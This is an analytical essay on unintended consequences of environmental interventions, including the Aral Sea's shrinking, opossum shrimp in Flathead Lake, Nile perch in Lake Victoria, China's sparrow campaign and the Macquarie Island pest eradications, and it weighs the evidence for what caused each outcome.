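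The deltas dried out mainly because the rivers stopped flooding them, and would have done so even if the sea had kept its level. In the Syr Darya delta, the area of natural lakes fell from 500 square kilometres in 1960 to a few tens in 1974. By 1980, the Amu Darya delta had lost half its riverside forest and 81 per cent of its hayfields and pastures. Trappers there took 650,000 muskrat skins in 1960, but 2,500 a year by the 1980s. Of the 173 animal species that had lived around the sea, mostly in the deltas, 38 survived.

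By changing the climate, the expansion of cotton made part of the Amu Darya delta unsuitable for the crop. At Kungrad, a delta town that was about 100 kilometres from the water by the late 1980s, May was about 3°C warmer in 1960–81 than in 1935–60, and October was 0.7 to 1.5°C colder. Records from one weather station are not enough to separate the effect of the sea from that of the drying delta around it. But a warmer May and a colder October are what one would expect from losing a large lake, whereas a general warming would have raised both temperatures. In the north of the delta the growing season became about ten days shorter, and cotton farms had to switch to rice, which needs a great deal of water.

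Soviet scientists estimated that a 15-metre fall in the sea would lower the water table near the coast by 7 to 12 metres and affect it up to 170 kilometres inland. The sea had fallen that far by 1990. Wells and springs dried up, and the remaining river water was salty and polluted. The government began building a 200-kilometre pipeline, at a cost of 200 million rubles, to bring cleaner water from an upstream reservoir to the delta city of Nukus.

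### Illness and its causes

People in the region were in very poor health by the late 1980s. Kenneth Frederick, writing in Resources after a 1990 symposium in Nukus, reports that typhoid had increased almost thirtyfold in fifteen years and hepatitis sevenfold. Infant mortality in the region was over 50 per 1,000, against 23 for the whole Soviet Union. Frederick doesn't separate the causes behind these figures, and the shrinking of the sea caused only some of the illness and deaths.

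The best-supported link is between bad drinking water and intestinal disease, because typhoid and some forms of hepatitis spread through contaminated water. Irrigation contributed to the contamination by reducing the rivers' flow and returning dirty drainage water to them. But poor sanitation would have had the same effect, and doctors may also have been recording a larger share of cases.

Researchers found pesticides from the cotton fields in mothers' milk, and in 1987 contamination in fish ended commercial fishing on Sarykamysh, a lake formed by irrigation drainage. The pesticides would have been dangerous even if the sea had stayed full, although larger rivers would have diluted them.

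The evidence on dust is weaker. Micklin and colleagues attribute respiratory illness to blowing salt and dust, and poorer diets to the loss of fish. Both links are plausible, but to establish how much illness the dust caused, researchers would have to compare dusty districts with equally poor ones that had little dust. The link to oesophageal cancer is weaker still. Frederick gives its incidence as 50 times the world average, but a high rate doesn't show that the rate rose, and cancers usually take many years to develop.

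Poverty and poor medical care probably explain much of the infant mortality. According to the United Nations University, Kazakhstan and Kirghizia had the highest rates in the Soviet Union, even though Kirghizia is a mountain republic far upstream of the sea. Rates above 110 per 1,000 in one district of Karakalpakstan, the republic around the Amu Darya delta, suggest that local conditions raised mortality further, though people may have cited that district because its rates were extreme.

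### Whether irrigation produced the cotton

The planners got their irrigated land. By Micklin's figures, it grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 7.6 million in 1987. EC IFAS, part of the fund that the Central Asian states set up for the sea, gives a larger increase, from 4.3 million to 8.2 million by 1990. Uzbekistan grew more than two-thirds of Soviet cotton and became the world's second-largest exporter of cotton fibre, after the United States. The Soviet Union had been a net exporter of cotton since the 1930s, so the later expansion went beyond self-sufficiency. Tarr and Trushin note that the government also wanted foreign currency.

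By the 1980s, planting more land with cotton no longer increased the harvest. Reported yields in the five republics fell from 2,840 kilograms a hectare in 1976–80 to 2,300 in 1987. That year the republics grew 7 per cent less cotton on 15 per cent more land than in 1976–80, despite using more fertiliser. Farms had targets to meet and may have exaggerated the earlier harvests, but salt in the soil had certainly become a serious problem. Frederick cites Soviet research that found moderate to strong salinity in 60 per cent of Uzbekistan's irrigated soils in 1985. Tarr and Trushin give lower figures for the end of the century, classifying 52 per cent of the irrigated land as saline and about a fifth of it as severely or moderately so. Growing cotton on the same fields year after year also exhausted the soil.

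Unlined canals caused some of the waste, often losing 20 per cent or more of their water through seepage. Sherwood puts the Karakum Canal's losses at more than half. Lining all the canals with concrete would have saved less than these figures suggest, because people could reuse some of the seepage.

Soviet estimates of the damage varied widely. A 1979 study estimated the total for Uzbekistan at 5.4 to 5.7 billion rubles. A 1983 study estimated annual losses along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles, with 42 per cent in farming and 31 per cent in fisheries. In that area at least, the largest loss was to farming, which the policy was meant to benefit. Harm to living and working conditions made up only 6 per cent, or less than 6 million rubles a year. That is under 3 per cent of the price of the Nukus pipeline, so the study must have left out most of the harm to people. Micklin considered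 none of the damage figures accurate.

### Whether cotton was the right crop

Tarr and Trushin conclude that if growers had paid the real cost of water, Central Asia would not have had a comparative advantage in cotton, so it would have done better to produce other things and import more cotton. This is an informed judgement, because they do not estimate the cost of the water or calculate what growers would have earned from cotton after paying it.

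Tarr and Trushin also argue that the way farms were organised wasted land and water. In 1925–28 the Soviet government gave peasant families long leases on irrigated land, and cotton yields in Uzbekistan doubled within two years. In the 1930s Stalin forced the families into collective farms, and the state paid them far less than the world price for their cotton. With better incentives, farmers might have grown more cotton on less land. Tarr and Trushin think it possible that this would have saved enough water to prevent the disaster.

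Irrigation supported the region's people, who numbered nearly 40 million by the late 1980s and were increasing by about 2.7 per cent a year. But their dependence on irrigation is a better argument for irrigating the land than for growing so much cotton on it. In the late nineteenth century cotton took up a third of the irrigated land. After 1960 it took up about 61 per cent of Uzbekistan's arable land, a degree of specialisation found nowhere else in the world. Replacing some of the cotton with food crops would have fed more people, but it would have helped the sea only if the farms had also used less water.

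### Why efforts to save the sea failed

The Soviet government reduced waste in the 1980s. Farms withdrew 120 cubic kilometres of water in 1980 and 104 in 1987, even though they irrigated 17 per cent more land. The sea gained little because crops took up a larger share of the water and less of it drained back to the rivers, so the amount that did not return probably stayed about the same.

Keeping the sea at its 1987 size would have required about 30 cubic kilometres of river water a year, but in the early 1980s it received about 5. Soviet experts thought that renovating the irrigation systems could realistically save another 10 to 22 cubic kilometres, at a cost that might reach 95 billion rubles. The growing population would have needed most of that water.

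Many Central Asian officials hoped instead for the canal from Siberia, whose first stage would have taken about 6 per cent of the flow of the river Ob. Some scientists and a group of Russian writers feared severe damage to the northern regions that would lose the water. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. He and his advisers considered the canal a poor investment and thought local measures would be cheaper and more effective, so the government stopped the project in 1986.

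Tarr and Trushin believe that the canal would probably have prevented the disaster. That seems too optimistic. Even if all 27 cubic kilometres a year from the first stage had reached the sea, they would only just have kept it at its 1987 size. Irrigation also had priority for the water, and Frederick warned that bringing in more might allow the existing waste to spread. Russia and Uzbekistan have discussed the canal again since 2000, but Micklin and colleagues think trying to revive it is futile.

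In March 1991, the Supreme Soviet declared the region a disaster area. The state had little money left, and according to Sherwood the agencies that had caused the crisis controlled what remained. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving the sea to five new states whose economies depended on irrigation. By 2010 the basin had 8.2 million hectares of irrigated land.

In principle, people could still refill the sea. Micklin and colleagues calculate that refilling it would take more than a century with 56 cubic kilometres of river water a year, though the sea would regain most of its area within 45 years. They consider a full refill very unlikely because countries would have to give up a substantial part of their irrigated land.

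### The recovery of the northern sea

The sea split in 1987–89 into a small northern sea fed by the Syr Darya and a large southern one fed by the Amu Darya. Micklin had expected the north to consist of several small brine lakes by 2000, but damming the channel through which its water drained south prevented this. Local authorities built an earthen dyke there in 1992, and the northern sea's level rose to more than 43 metres before a storm destroyed the dyke in April 1999, killing two people. Kazakhstan and the World Bank replaced it in 2005 with the Kok-Aral dam, a 13-kilometre dyke with concrete gates. The dam cost $23.2 million, or $85.8 million with related works along the river.

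The dam works because the northern sea is small enough for the Syr Darya to maintain. Holding it at 42 metres takes about 3.2 cubic kilometres of river water a year, and between 1992 and 2016 it received an average of 5.9. The gates let the surplus flow south, carrying salt out, so the northern sea is no longer a true terminal lake. Its salinity was about 30 grams per litre in 1989. In 2019 it was between 10 and 11 grams per kilogram in a western bay, according to *Consequences of the Aral Sea restoration for its present physical state* (Kirillin, Shatwell and Izhitskiy, 2025). Micklin and colleagues give a lower figure of 7 grams per litre from measurements at the dam and on the north shore.

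Native fish returned from the river, and the catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016. That was an eighth of the 48,000 tonnes caught in the whole sea in 1957. Millions of fish pass over the dam's gates and die in the saltier water beyond. Euronews (2026) reports ten fish processing plants in the area and annual exports of 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes, including fish from 160 other lakes in the region.

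The recovery has not been steady. Micklin and colleagues estimated the northern sea's volume at 28.8 cubic kilometres in June 2018. By 2022 it was 18.9, according to UZ24's *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026). Different methods may explain some of the gap, but a Kazakh official quoted in Kun.uz's *Water volume in northern part of the Aral increasing* (2024) confirmed that the sea had been shrinking for several years before 2024. In September 2025 Kazakhstan's water ministry announced a record increase, to 24.1 cubic kilometres, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Sees Record Water Recovery in Northern Aral Sea* (2025). The ministry said about 5 cubic kilometres had flowed in since 2023. Evaporation should have removed most or all of that, so the official inflow and volume figures are hard to reconcile.

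Korzhumbekova's *Aral Sea Restoration Continues as More Water Arrives* reports that the sea held 23.5 cubic kilometres of water by the 2026 irrigation season. The government is rebuilding the dam with the World Bank and wants to raise the volume to 34 cubic kilometres by 2030. The Syr Darya would have to deliver more than 5 cubic kilometres a year to meet that target and replace what evaporates. It delivered 2.6 in 2024, according to *Section 2. Water management situation in the Aral Sea basin*, from the regional water portal CAWater-Info. A higher dam can store water from wet years but does not increase the river's flow. Fishermen have told the water minister that some farmers upstream exceed their water limits, and have asked for stricter controls.

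The southern sea gets less water because of the dam. The builders must have accepted this, since they built it to keep water in the north.

### The southern sea, the dry bed and the Qosh Tepa Canal

The southern sea is still shrinking. Its shallow eastern basin covered about 2,500 square kilometres in June 2018 but 0.13 square kilometres in September 2024. The deeper western basin covered 1,952 square kilometres and is far too salty for fish. In 2024 the southern sea received no water from the northern sea or the Amu Darya delta, only 0.6 cubic kilometres of farm drainage that a collector carried towards its dry bed. Micklin and colleagues expect groundwater, drainage, rain and snow to preserve a lake in the western basin even if the rivers stop completely, but this lake would have little ecological or economic value.

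The Amu Darya delta received 2.6 cubic kilometres of water in 2024, including drainage and canal water. Regional researchers recommend at least 3.5 in a dry year and 8 in a wet one. Upstream, Turkmenistan withdrew 20 cubic kilometres from the river's basin, Uzbekistan 19 and Tajikistan 9. Kabar's *Central Asia faces lower irrigation water reserves in 2026* reports that the delta and the sea received only two-thirds of their planned water over a four-month period.

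Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan are trying to stabilise the exposed seabed, mainly with saxaul, a desert shrub that tolerates salt and holds down loose soil. The Kazakh programme covers 1.1 million hectares, according to *Обмеление Каспия и экосистема Арала* in the newspaper Ak Zhaiyk. That is about a fifth of the seabed exposed since 1960. The area planted is a poor measure of success because many plants may die. In the 1980s Soviet foresters planted shrubs only on small areas with the best conditions, and even there few survived. Kazakhstan also plans a forest reserve of more than 1.3 million hectares, according to The Times of Central Asia.

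Afghanistan is building the Qosh Tepa Canal to take irrigation water from the Amu Darya. *Use of Remote Sensing Data to Study the Aral Sea Basin* includes satellite images of the construction. So little water now reaches the delta that even a modest withdrawal could have a large effect there. If the canal took 3 cubic kilometres a year and the countries downstream did not reduce their own withdrawals, it would take more than the delta received in 2024.

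Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan could protect the delta by using less water, but their farmers are already short of it. In the 2024 growing season, Turkmenistan received 26 per cent less than its quota on the lower Amu Darya, and Uzbekistan received 29 per cent less. The river's published quotas cover these two countries and Tajikistan, but not Afghanistan.

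## Measured outcomes of four other interventions

Researchers have also measured what followed four other interventions, in Montana, East Africa and China, and on an Australian island near Antarctica. In each case something else changed at about the same time, so they have had to work out how much of the damage the intervention caused.

### Opossum shrimp in the Flathead catchment

Flathead Lake, in north-western Montana, is one of the largest natural lakes in the western United States. In the early 1980s its main sport fish was the kokanee, a kind of sockeye salmon that never goes to sea. People introduced kokanee to the lake in 1916, and the fish later replaced the native cutthroat trout as the anglers' favourite.

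Between 1968 and 1975, Montana's Department of Fish, Wildlife, and Parks put opossum shrimp, crustaceans one or two centimetres long, into three lakes in the upper Flathead catchment. Fisheries managers across the region were using these shrimp as extra food for kokanee salmon. The department did not stock Flathead Lake, but the shrimp drifted downstream and appeared there in 1981. Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991) traced the effects in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement*.

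The shrimp gained their reputation in Kootenay Lake, British Columbia, where managers released them in 1949 to feed rainbow trout. The lake's kokanee began to grow much faster and larger, and managers then introduced the shrimp to more than 100 other lakes in the north-western United States and Canada.

In most of those lakes, kokanee hardly ate the shrimp. Kokanee feed near the surface by day, especially around dawn and dusk. Opossum shrimp spend the day on or near the bottom, more than 30 metres down, and swim up at night, when kokanee are poor at catching them. At midday on 16 August 1988, all the shrimp that Spencer and colleagues netted in the middle of Flathead Lake were at the bottom.

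At night the shrimp ate zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that kokanee salmon also live on. They preferred water fleas, which swim slowly and are the main food of adult kokanee. Managers had introduced the shrimp as extra food for the salmon, but the shrimp competed with the salmon for zooplankton.

Kootenay Lake was different because rising currents carried shrimp from the deep centre of the lake into a shallow bay, where they had no deep water to hide in by day. Spencer and colleagues take this explanation from a 1972 paper by the biologist T. G. Northcote, which came too late for Montana's first stockings in 1968 but three years before the last one. Even at Kootenay, the benefit lasted only about two decades. The kokanee there declined in the 1970s, reportedly because a large new dam upstream changed the water's flow and trapped nutrients.

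The table shows the changes in the Flathead system. The salmon and eagle counts come from McDonald Creek, the main spawning stream, which is in Glacier National Park, 100 kilometres upstream of Flathead Lake.

| | Before the shrimp became abundant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Water fleas per litre of lake water | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| Peak count of spawning kokanee | 26,000–118,000 (1979–85) | 330 (1987), 50 (1989) |
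| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often over 100,000 (to 1985) | Under 6,000 (1987), none reported (1988–89) |
| Peak count of bald eagles | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
| Visits to the eagle-viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Under 1,000 (1989) |

The eagles had gathered at the creek each autumn to eat the salmon, along with gulls, otters, coyotes and grizzly bears. For many years this was the eagles' densest concentration south of Canada. Researchers had put wing markers on 121 of the creek's eagles, and hardly any of these birds turned up at two reservoirs where eagle numbers were rising. This was evidence against the local press's suggestion that the eagles had simply moved there. Several hundred eagles still passed through the creek area on migration but did not stay long. Spencer and colleagues feared that more young eagles would starve on the way south or in winter, but they had not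 measured this.

The eagle gathering that the shrimp ruined was itself an accidental result of fish stocking. Observers first recorded it in 1939, four years after they first saw kokanee in the creek. Its loss still mattered to the eagles, because the bison carcasses and wild salmon runs that had once fed them elsewhere had mostly disappeared.

The shrimp were very probably the main cause of the kokanee collapse, though older pressures may have made it faster. Two hydroelectric dams changed the water level and left eggs to dry out, and anglers often took half or more of the adult fish in a year. But the dams had stood for decades, and the lake still held several hundred thousand adult kokanee in the mid-1980s. Most of the young came from McDonald Creek, which the dams did not disturb. The population then collapsed within about two years of the first large increase in shrimp. Kokanee had also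 declined in other lakes after managers introduced the shrimp there.

The shrimp may have reduced kokanee numbers in other ways besides competing with them for food. Lake trout, which eat kokanee, had lived in Flathead Lake since 1905. According to *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem*, a later study, they remained scarce for 80 years until the shrimp became established. Young lake trout can feed at the bottom, where the shrimp spend the day, so the shrimp, which were meant to feed the kokanee, also helped their predator. Spencer and colleagues already suspected this in 1991.

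Scientists have changed their explanation for a slight increase in algae. Spencer and colleagues attributed it to extra nutrients in the water, because their experiments did not suggest that the loss of zooplankton was responsible. The later study concluded that the shrimp's effects extended to the algae. Flathead Lake Biological Station's *Flathead Lake Trophic Cascade* now gives the same explanation, although Spencer and Stanford worked at the station when they argued against it.

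### Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, which Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania share, had hundreds of species of haplochromine cichlids, most of them found nowhere else. Some colonial fisheries officials considered these small, bony fish a poor catch and proposed adding Nile perch, a predator that can grow as long as a person. They expected the perch to eat the cichlids and grow into large fish that people wanted to buy.

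It has never been entirely clear who put Nile perch in Lake Victoria. Pringle (2005), in *The Origins of the Nile Perch in Lake Victoria*, concludes that members of the Uganda Game and Fisheries Department secretly released them several times in the mid-1950s, partly for sport fishing and partly to support the commercial fishery. A second article by Pringle (2005) gives the department's account, that the introduction was accidental. Officials had legally released perch in 1955 at the Owen Falls Dam, where the Nile leaves the lake, and the department maintained that some must have entered the lake through the turbines.

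Scientists at the East African Fisheries Research Organization opposed the introduction. The best-known objection in print is a 1960 article by the biologist Geoffrey Fryer. He expected the lake to produce a smaller weight of perch than of the fish they ate, because a predator turns only a small part of its food into flesh. He also thought it reckless to add a large predator when nobody could predict the result.

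By then the perch were probably already in the lake. Opposition weakened once people found the fish breeding there, and officials openly released more in 1962 and 1963. Whoever made the first releases had largely settled the argument before Fryer published his side. Pringle also thinks the scientists failed partly because they could not engage effectively with politics.

For about twenty years the perch had little visible effect. In the early 1980s their numbers surged, and many biologists blamed them for the decline or extinction of several hundred cichlid species. Predation would explain the losses but not the delay, since the perch had plenty of food all along.

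Practical Fishkeeping's *Nile perch population explosion studied* reports on research suggesting that trawlers, which began catching cichlids in the 1970s, started the cichlids' decline before perch numbers rose. While cichlids were abundant, they may have prevented most young perch from surviving. On this account, as cichlid numbers fell, more perch survived and ate the cichlids that were left, which made the collapse much worse.

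The water was also changing. Nutrients from farmland and growing towns fed algae, which used up oxygen in the deeper water as they died and decayed. Murkier water made it harder for cichlids, which choose mates partly by colour, to recognise their own species. These changes could have harmed the cichlids even without the perch. Balirwa, Chapman and colleagues (2003), in *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin*, note that the lake's ecology changed dramatically at the same time as its fish.

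Some evidence indicates that the perch themselves did much of the harm. Balirwa and colleagues report that native species had begun to recover, and suggest that heavy fishing of the perch may have helped. If dirty water had been the whole problem, catching perch should have made little difference. However, the recovery of surviving species does not show how many others the perch eliminated.

The introduction worked by the officials' own standard. The catch grew several times over, factories around the lake exported perch fillets, and Balirwa and colleagues describe Lake Victoria as Africa's most important inland fishery. Fryer was right that predators use food inefficiently, but fishermen had never caught most of the cichlids, so people could land more fish even if the lake produced less. Part of the increase also came from using more boats and nets.

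The perch introduction is better described as a trade than a failure, but it was badly handled, because a government department appears to have carried it out in secret and against the advice of the region's fisheries scientists. The officials expected the perch to eat cichlids, which was the purpose of the plan, but they probably did not foresee that hundreds of species would disappear, even though Fryer had warned against the introduction. The export figures do not show how much of the money or the fish stayed with the people around the lake.

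### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong, the chairman of China's Communist Party, that sparrows were eating their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests for the country to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats, which were listed because they spread disease.

*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of the campaign, reports that biologists widely objected to including sparrows. Sparrows eat mostly grain in winter, but in spring and summer they also eat many insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their chicks' diet. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import more sparrows. Zhu told Mao that the country needed more research before it decided.

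Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people destroyed nests, smashed eggs and shot at sparrows with slingshots. They also banged pots and pans to keep the birds flying until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed an estimated two billion sparrows in two years. By 1959 there were reports of insect outbreaks in the countryside and of city trees stripped of their leaves. That November the Academy's party secretary, Zhang Jinfu, sent Mao a report with detailed figures on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. China is often said to have then imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues found this difficult to confirm.

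Between 1959 and 1961, an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people in China starved to death. Historians had long suspected that the sparrow campaign contributed to the famine, and Frank and colleagues tried to measure how much it did.

Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so the researchers estimated how suitable each county was for them from present-day birdwatching records and data on climate, soil and elevation. They took harvest figures from county gazetteers, which are local histories published mostly in the 1990s. They trust these more than the official statistics of the time, because local officials were under pressure to report meeting national targets. Their sample covers 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965.

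They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed rather than how they differed to begin with. In simplified form, their equation for county *c* in year *t* is:

harvest(*c*, *t*) = *β*(*t*) × suitability(*c*) + county effect(*c*) + year effect(*t*) + error.

The county effect covers lasting differences between places, such as their soil. The year effect covers anything that affected all counties equally in a given year. After accounting for both, *β*(*t*) measures how much better or worse the harvest was in counties that suited sparrows, relative to 1957, the last year before the mass killing. If harvests across counties would have changed in parallel without the killing, a fall in *β* after 1957 measures the damage from losing the sparrows.

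From 1958 to 1961, harvests in counties that suited sparrows fell behind those in other counties, which they had not been doing before the campaign. A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows than another lost an extra 3,129 tonnes of rice and 1,145 tonnes of wheat a year, or 5.3 and 8.7 per cent of the average harvests. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing sparrows accounted for nearly two million deaths and 19.6 per cent of the national fall in crop yields. Those deaths would be 4 to 12 per cent of the famine's total, depending on which estimate of the total is right.

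Poor harvests and state grain collection both contributed to these deaths. The state took a quota of each county's grain and raised the quotas especially in counties that suited sparrows, even though harvests there were falling. Frank and colleagues see this as a sign that the government believed harvests would grow once the sparrows were gone.

The study's measure of sparrows is indirect and matches only loosely the numbers that provinces reported killing. The study has no insect counts, so the central step in its argument, that pests multiplied and ate the crops, depends on anecdotes from the time. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose in the counties that suited sparrows. This fits the pest explanation, but from 1960 the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and people short of rice for any reason would have planted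 more.

The estimates for single years are imprecise, and many are compatible with no effect. The losses become clear only when the researchers combine the four years from 1958 to 1961. Even then, the result for wheat is uncertain in one version of the analysis, which divides the counties into two groups and adjusts for their population.

The most serious difficulty is that the campaign began together with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of collective farming and rapid industrial growth, which disrupted agriculture everywhere. If officials enforced the Leap more harshly in places that suited sparrows, the estimated effect of losing sparrows would include damage caused by the Leap. Frank and colleagues checked this by controlling for steel production, grain quotas, livestock and farm machinery, and the effect remained. The same counties also tend to suit rats, but killing rats should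 have increased the harvest, so it could only have hidden some of the damage from losing sparrows.

Killing sparrows probably reduced harvests, since the gap between the two kinds of county opened when the campaign began. The figure of two million deaths is much less certain, because it depends on the estimated harvest losses, the records of deaths, and the assumption that nothing else about the Great Leap Forward hit these counties harder.

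China's campaign against sparrows is a poor example of expert failure, because a political leader overruled the specialists who objected to it. In Queensland, by contrast, specialists promoted the cane toad and dismissed the objections. VoxDev, a website that summarises economic research, calls the Chinese episode a warning about campaigns that override scientific consensus. As far as the study shows, the Chinese specialists did not predict a famine, but they knew what sparrows ate and asked for the research that might have prevented the mistake. Their evidence also helped to end the campaign two years later.

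### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island, a part of Tasmania about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, is a breeding ground for huge numbers of seabirds. Sealers brought cats there early in the nineteenth century, and rabbits followed in 1878. By the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and the rabbits were destroying the vegetation. From 1978, staff on the island infected rabbits with the deadly myxoma virus, and over the next two decades the plants grew back.

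The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service then set out to eliminate the cats, and removed the last one in 2000. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Watching Macquarie Island transform after a massive intervention* explains that the aim was to stop burrowing petrels from dying out on the island. Grey petrels bred there that same year for the first time in more than 80 years, and other species began to return from rocks offshore.

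But the rabbits multiplied as well. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the removal of the cats, which had been eating rabbits. They estimated from satellite images that the vegetation had changed over nearly 40 per cent of the island by 2007, with moderate to severe change on almost 20 per cent, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. If they were right, removing the cats to protect birds had indirectly harmed the island's plants.

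Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that the virus was a more likely explanation. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the laboratory made its last batch in October 2000. That batch expired in April 2002, but staff kept using it over ever smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The island had therefore lost its cats and its main means of controlling rabbits at almost the same time. Bergstrom and colleagues had modelled the virus as either present or absent, so their model could not represent a gradual weakening.

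Cats also seemed to have done little to limit rabbit numbers in the past. Rabbits had established themselves when cats were already on the island, and were very numerous in the 1970s, before the virus was released, despite plenty of cats. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits a year. Dowding and colleagues answered that 2,000 female rabbits could produce almost 40,000 young in a season. They also suggested that two decades of regrowth had given the rabbits more to eat, and that warm autumns had helped their young survive.

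Keith Springer, one of Dowding's co-authors, worked for the parks service that had removed the cats, so he had an interest in the answer. That isn't a reason to reject the argument, because the dates of the virus supply don't depend on who reports them.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues defended their conclusion. They wrote that the cats had plenty of seabirds to eat when the rabbits first arrived, but that by 1997 seabirds were much scarcer and rabbits were the cats' main food. Staff had also released the virus about as often after 2000 as before. To test the objection, they reran their model for 1991 to 2006 using the number of rabbits that staff had shot each year with virus-soaked pellets. They set this number close to zero from 2003, after the last batch of virus had expired.

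In the new model, cats still had a large effect on rabbit numbers. The model used the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, so adding to the logarithm multiplies the population. With the lower of two sets of rabbit counts, the absence of cats added 0.165 to the logarithm, equivalent to 46 per cent, or about 20,000, more rabbits. With the higher set, it added 0.248, equivalent to 77 per cent, or about 40,000, more rabbits.

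Bergstrom and colleagues called the virus's effect small because its coefficient was only 0.00034, but that is the effect of shooting a single rabbit with the virus. If staff shot 500 in a year, the effect on the logarithm would be 500 × 0.00034 = 0.17, about the same as the cats' effect. With the higher set of counts, the virus's effect was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The new results support the view that cats mattered, but they do not show that the virus had little effect.

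They are also based on very little data. The cats had gone by the end of 2000, and in the model the virus has almost no effect from 2003, so only 2001 and 2002 show the island without cats but with the virus still working normally. Two years are too few to separate the causes, particularly if the virus was already weakening. The cats and the virus may also have worked together, as Dowding and colleagues point out, because the disease blinds rabbits and makes them easier for cats to catch. The most likely explanation is that losing both controls caused the increase, but the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

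The parks service had foreseen part of the problem. Its 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan gave this possibility a single sentence, and that managers who took it seriously would have prepared other methods as soon as they learned that virus production would stop. Both sides agree that the cats had to be removed. The managers failed to foresee the scale of the increase, and they had no fallback that could replace the virus quickly.

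### The eradication of the rabbits, rats and mice

In 2007 the Tasmanian and federal governments committed A$24.7 million to removing the rabbits, rats and mice. Dowding and colleagues disagree with some people's view that this was a cost of removing the cats. They point out that managers had planned since 1991 to deal with the other pests once they had suitable methods, and that poisoning the island would have cost about the same with cats on it. They say no method existed for removing rabbits and rodents from such a large island when the service decided to remove the cats.

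In *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, Springer (2016) describes how the project worked. Helicopters began spreading poisoned bait in June 2010, but bad weather stopped them after they had covered about 8 per cent of the island. Poison had also killed many scavenging seabirds, such as skuas and giant petrels, which ate the bodies of poisoned animals. Staff found 960 carcasses. The planners had expected such deaths, but the number led the federal government to order a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing it.

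The team had been ready to accept this side effect, but the failed first attempt showed them how to reduce it. Before trying again, they released a different rabbit virus in February 2011. It killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits, whose bodies had time to disappear before the helicopters returned in May. This time the team baited the whole island twice and found 1,464 carcasses, or 0.11 per hectare, compared with 0.93 the year before.

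Hunters with dogs then searched for survivors. They had expected more than a hundred rabbits but killed only 13. Over nearly three years, staff covered more than 92,000 kilometres on foot looking for rabbits, rats and mice. In 2014 the service declared the island free of all three.

The vegetation has since recovered strongly. Kris Carlyon, a biologist quoted in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* (2024), walked through tussock grass twice his height. He calls the seabird deaths "a price we were prepared to pay" and says those species are returning to their former numbers. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* found early signs that the island's albatrosses were breeding more successfully. Bird, Shaw and Fuller caution in *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as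 seabirds come back* (2024) that the seabirds' recovery has only just begun.

### Success elsewhere and the problem of causes

Managers who copied the stocking of Kootenay Lake knew that kokanee had grown there, but most of their lakes lacked the currents that made this growth possible. Queensland's entomologists made a similar mistake when they relied on the toads' success in Puerto Rico. An earlier success is a poor guide until people know what caused it. Early results can also mislead. The first Montana stockings took place while Kootenay's kokanee were still thriving, and the Nile perch would have seemed fairly harmless for its first twenty years.

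Evidence from elsewhere can be useful. Zhu's example from Prussia was two centuries old and came from another continent, but sparrows feed insects to their young in both Prussia and China. The Macquarie team drew on the removal of rats from Campbell Island, south of New Zealand, in 2001. Rats on both islands would eat the same kind of bait, and the team planned for the possibility that some animals on Macquarie would not eat it. By contrast, the earlier plan for the cats relied on a virus that had worked on Macquarie itself for twenty years, and the plan failed because a distant laboratory stopped making the virus.

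Finding out why an intervention went wrong is often harder than noticing that it did. For the shrimp, researchers could compare Flathead Lake with other stocked lakes and track where the shrimp went at night. For the sparrows, they could compare hundreds of counties but had no reliable counts of birds or insects. Lake Victoria and Macquarie Island are single sites where several things changed at once, and more precise measurements afterward cannot fully separate the effects. If the laboratory had kept producing myxoma virus for a few more years, researchers could have seen much more clearly from Macquarie's rabbit counts how many rabbits the cats had been keeping down.

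## How often biological control harms other species

The cane toad and the opossum shrimp are well known because they turned out badly, so they don't show how often biological control goes wrong. To find that out, researchers have to count every release, including the thousands that attracted no attention.

### How often releases succeed

BIOCAT, a database maintained by the international agricultural organisation CABI, is the fullest record of insects released against other insects. By the end of 2010 it listed 6,158 introductions of 2,384 species, counting each country that received a species separately. About a third of the introductions (2,007) produced a lasting population, and a tenth (620) brought a pest under satisfactory control. Practitioners often tried several enemies against the same pest, so the share of pests satisfactorily controlled was higher, at 29 per cent.

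Most releases therefore had no lasting effect, good or bad. Surveys usually calculate the harm rate by dividing the number of harmful agents by the number released, so an agent that dies out within a few weeks, and so can do little damage, lowers the rate.

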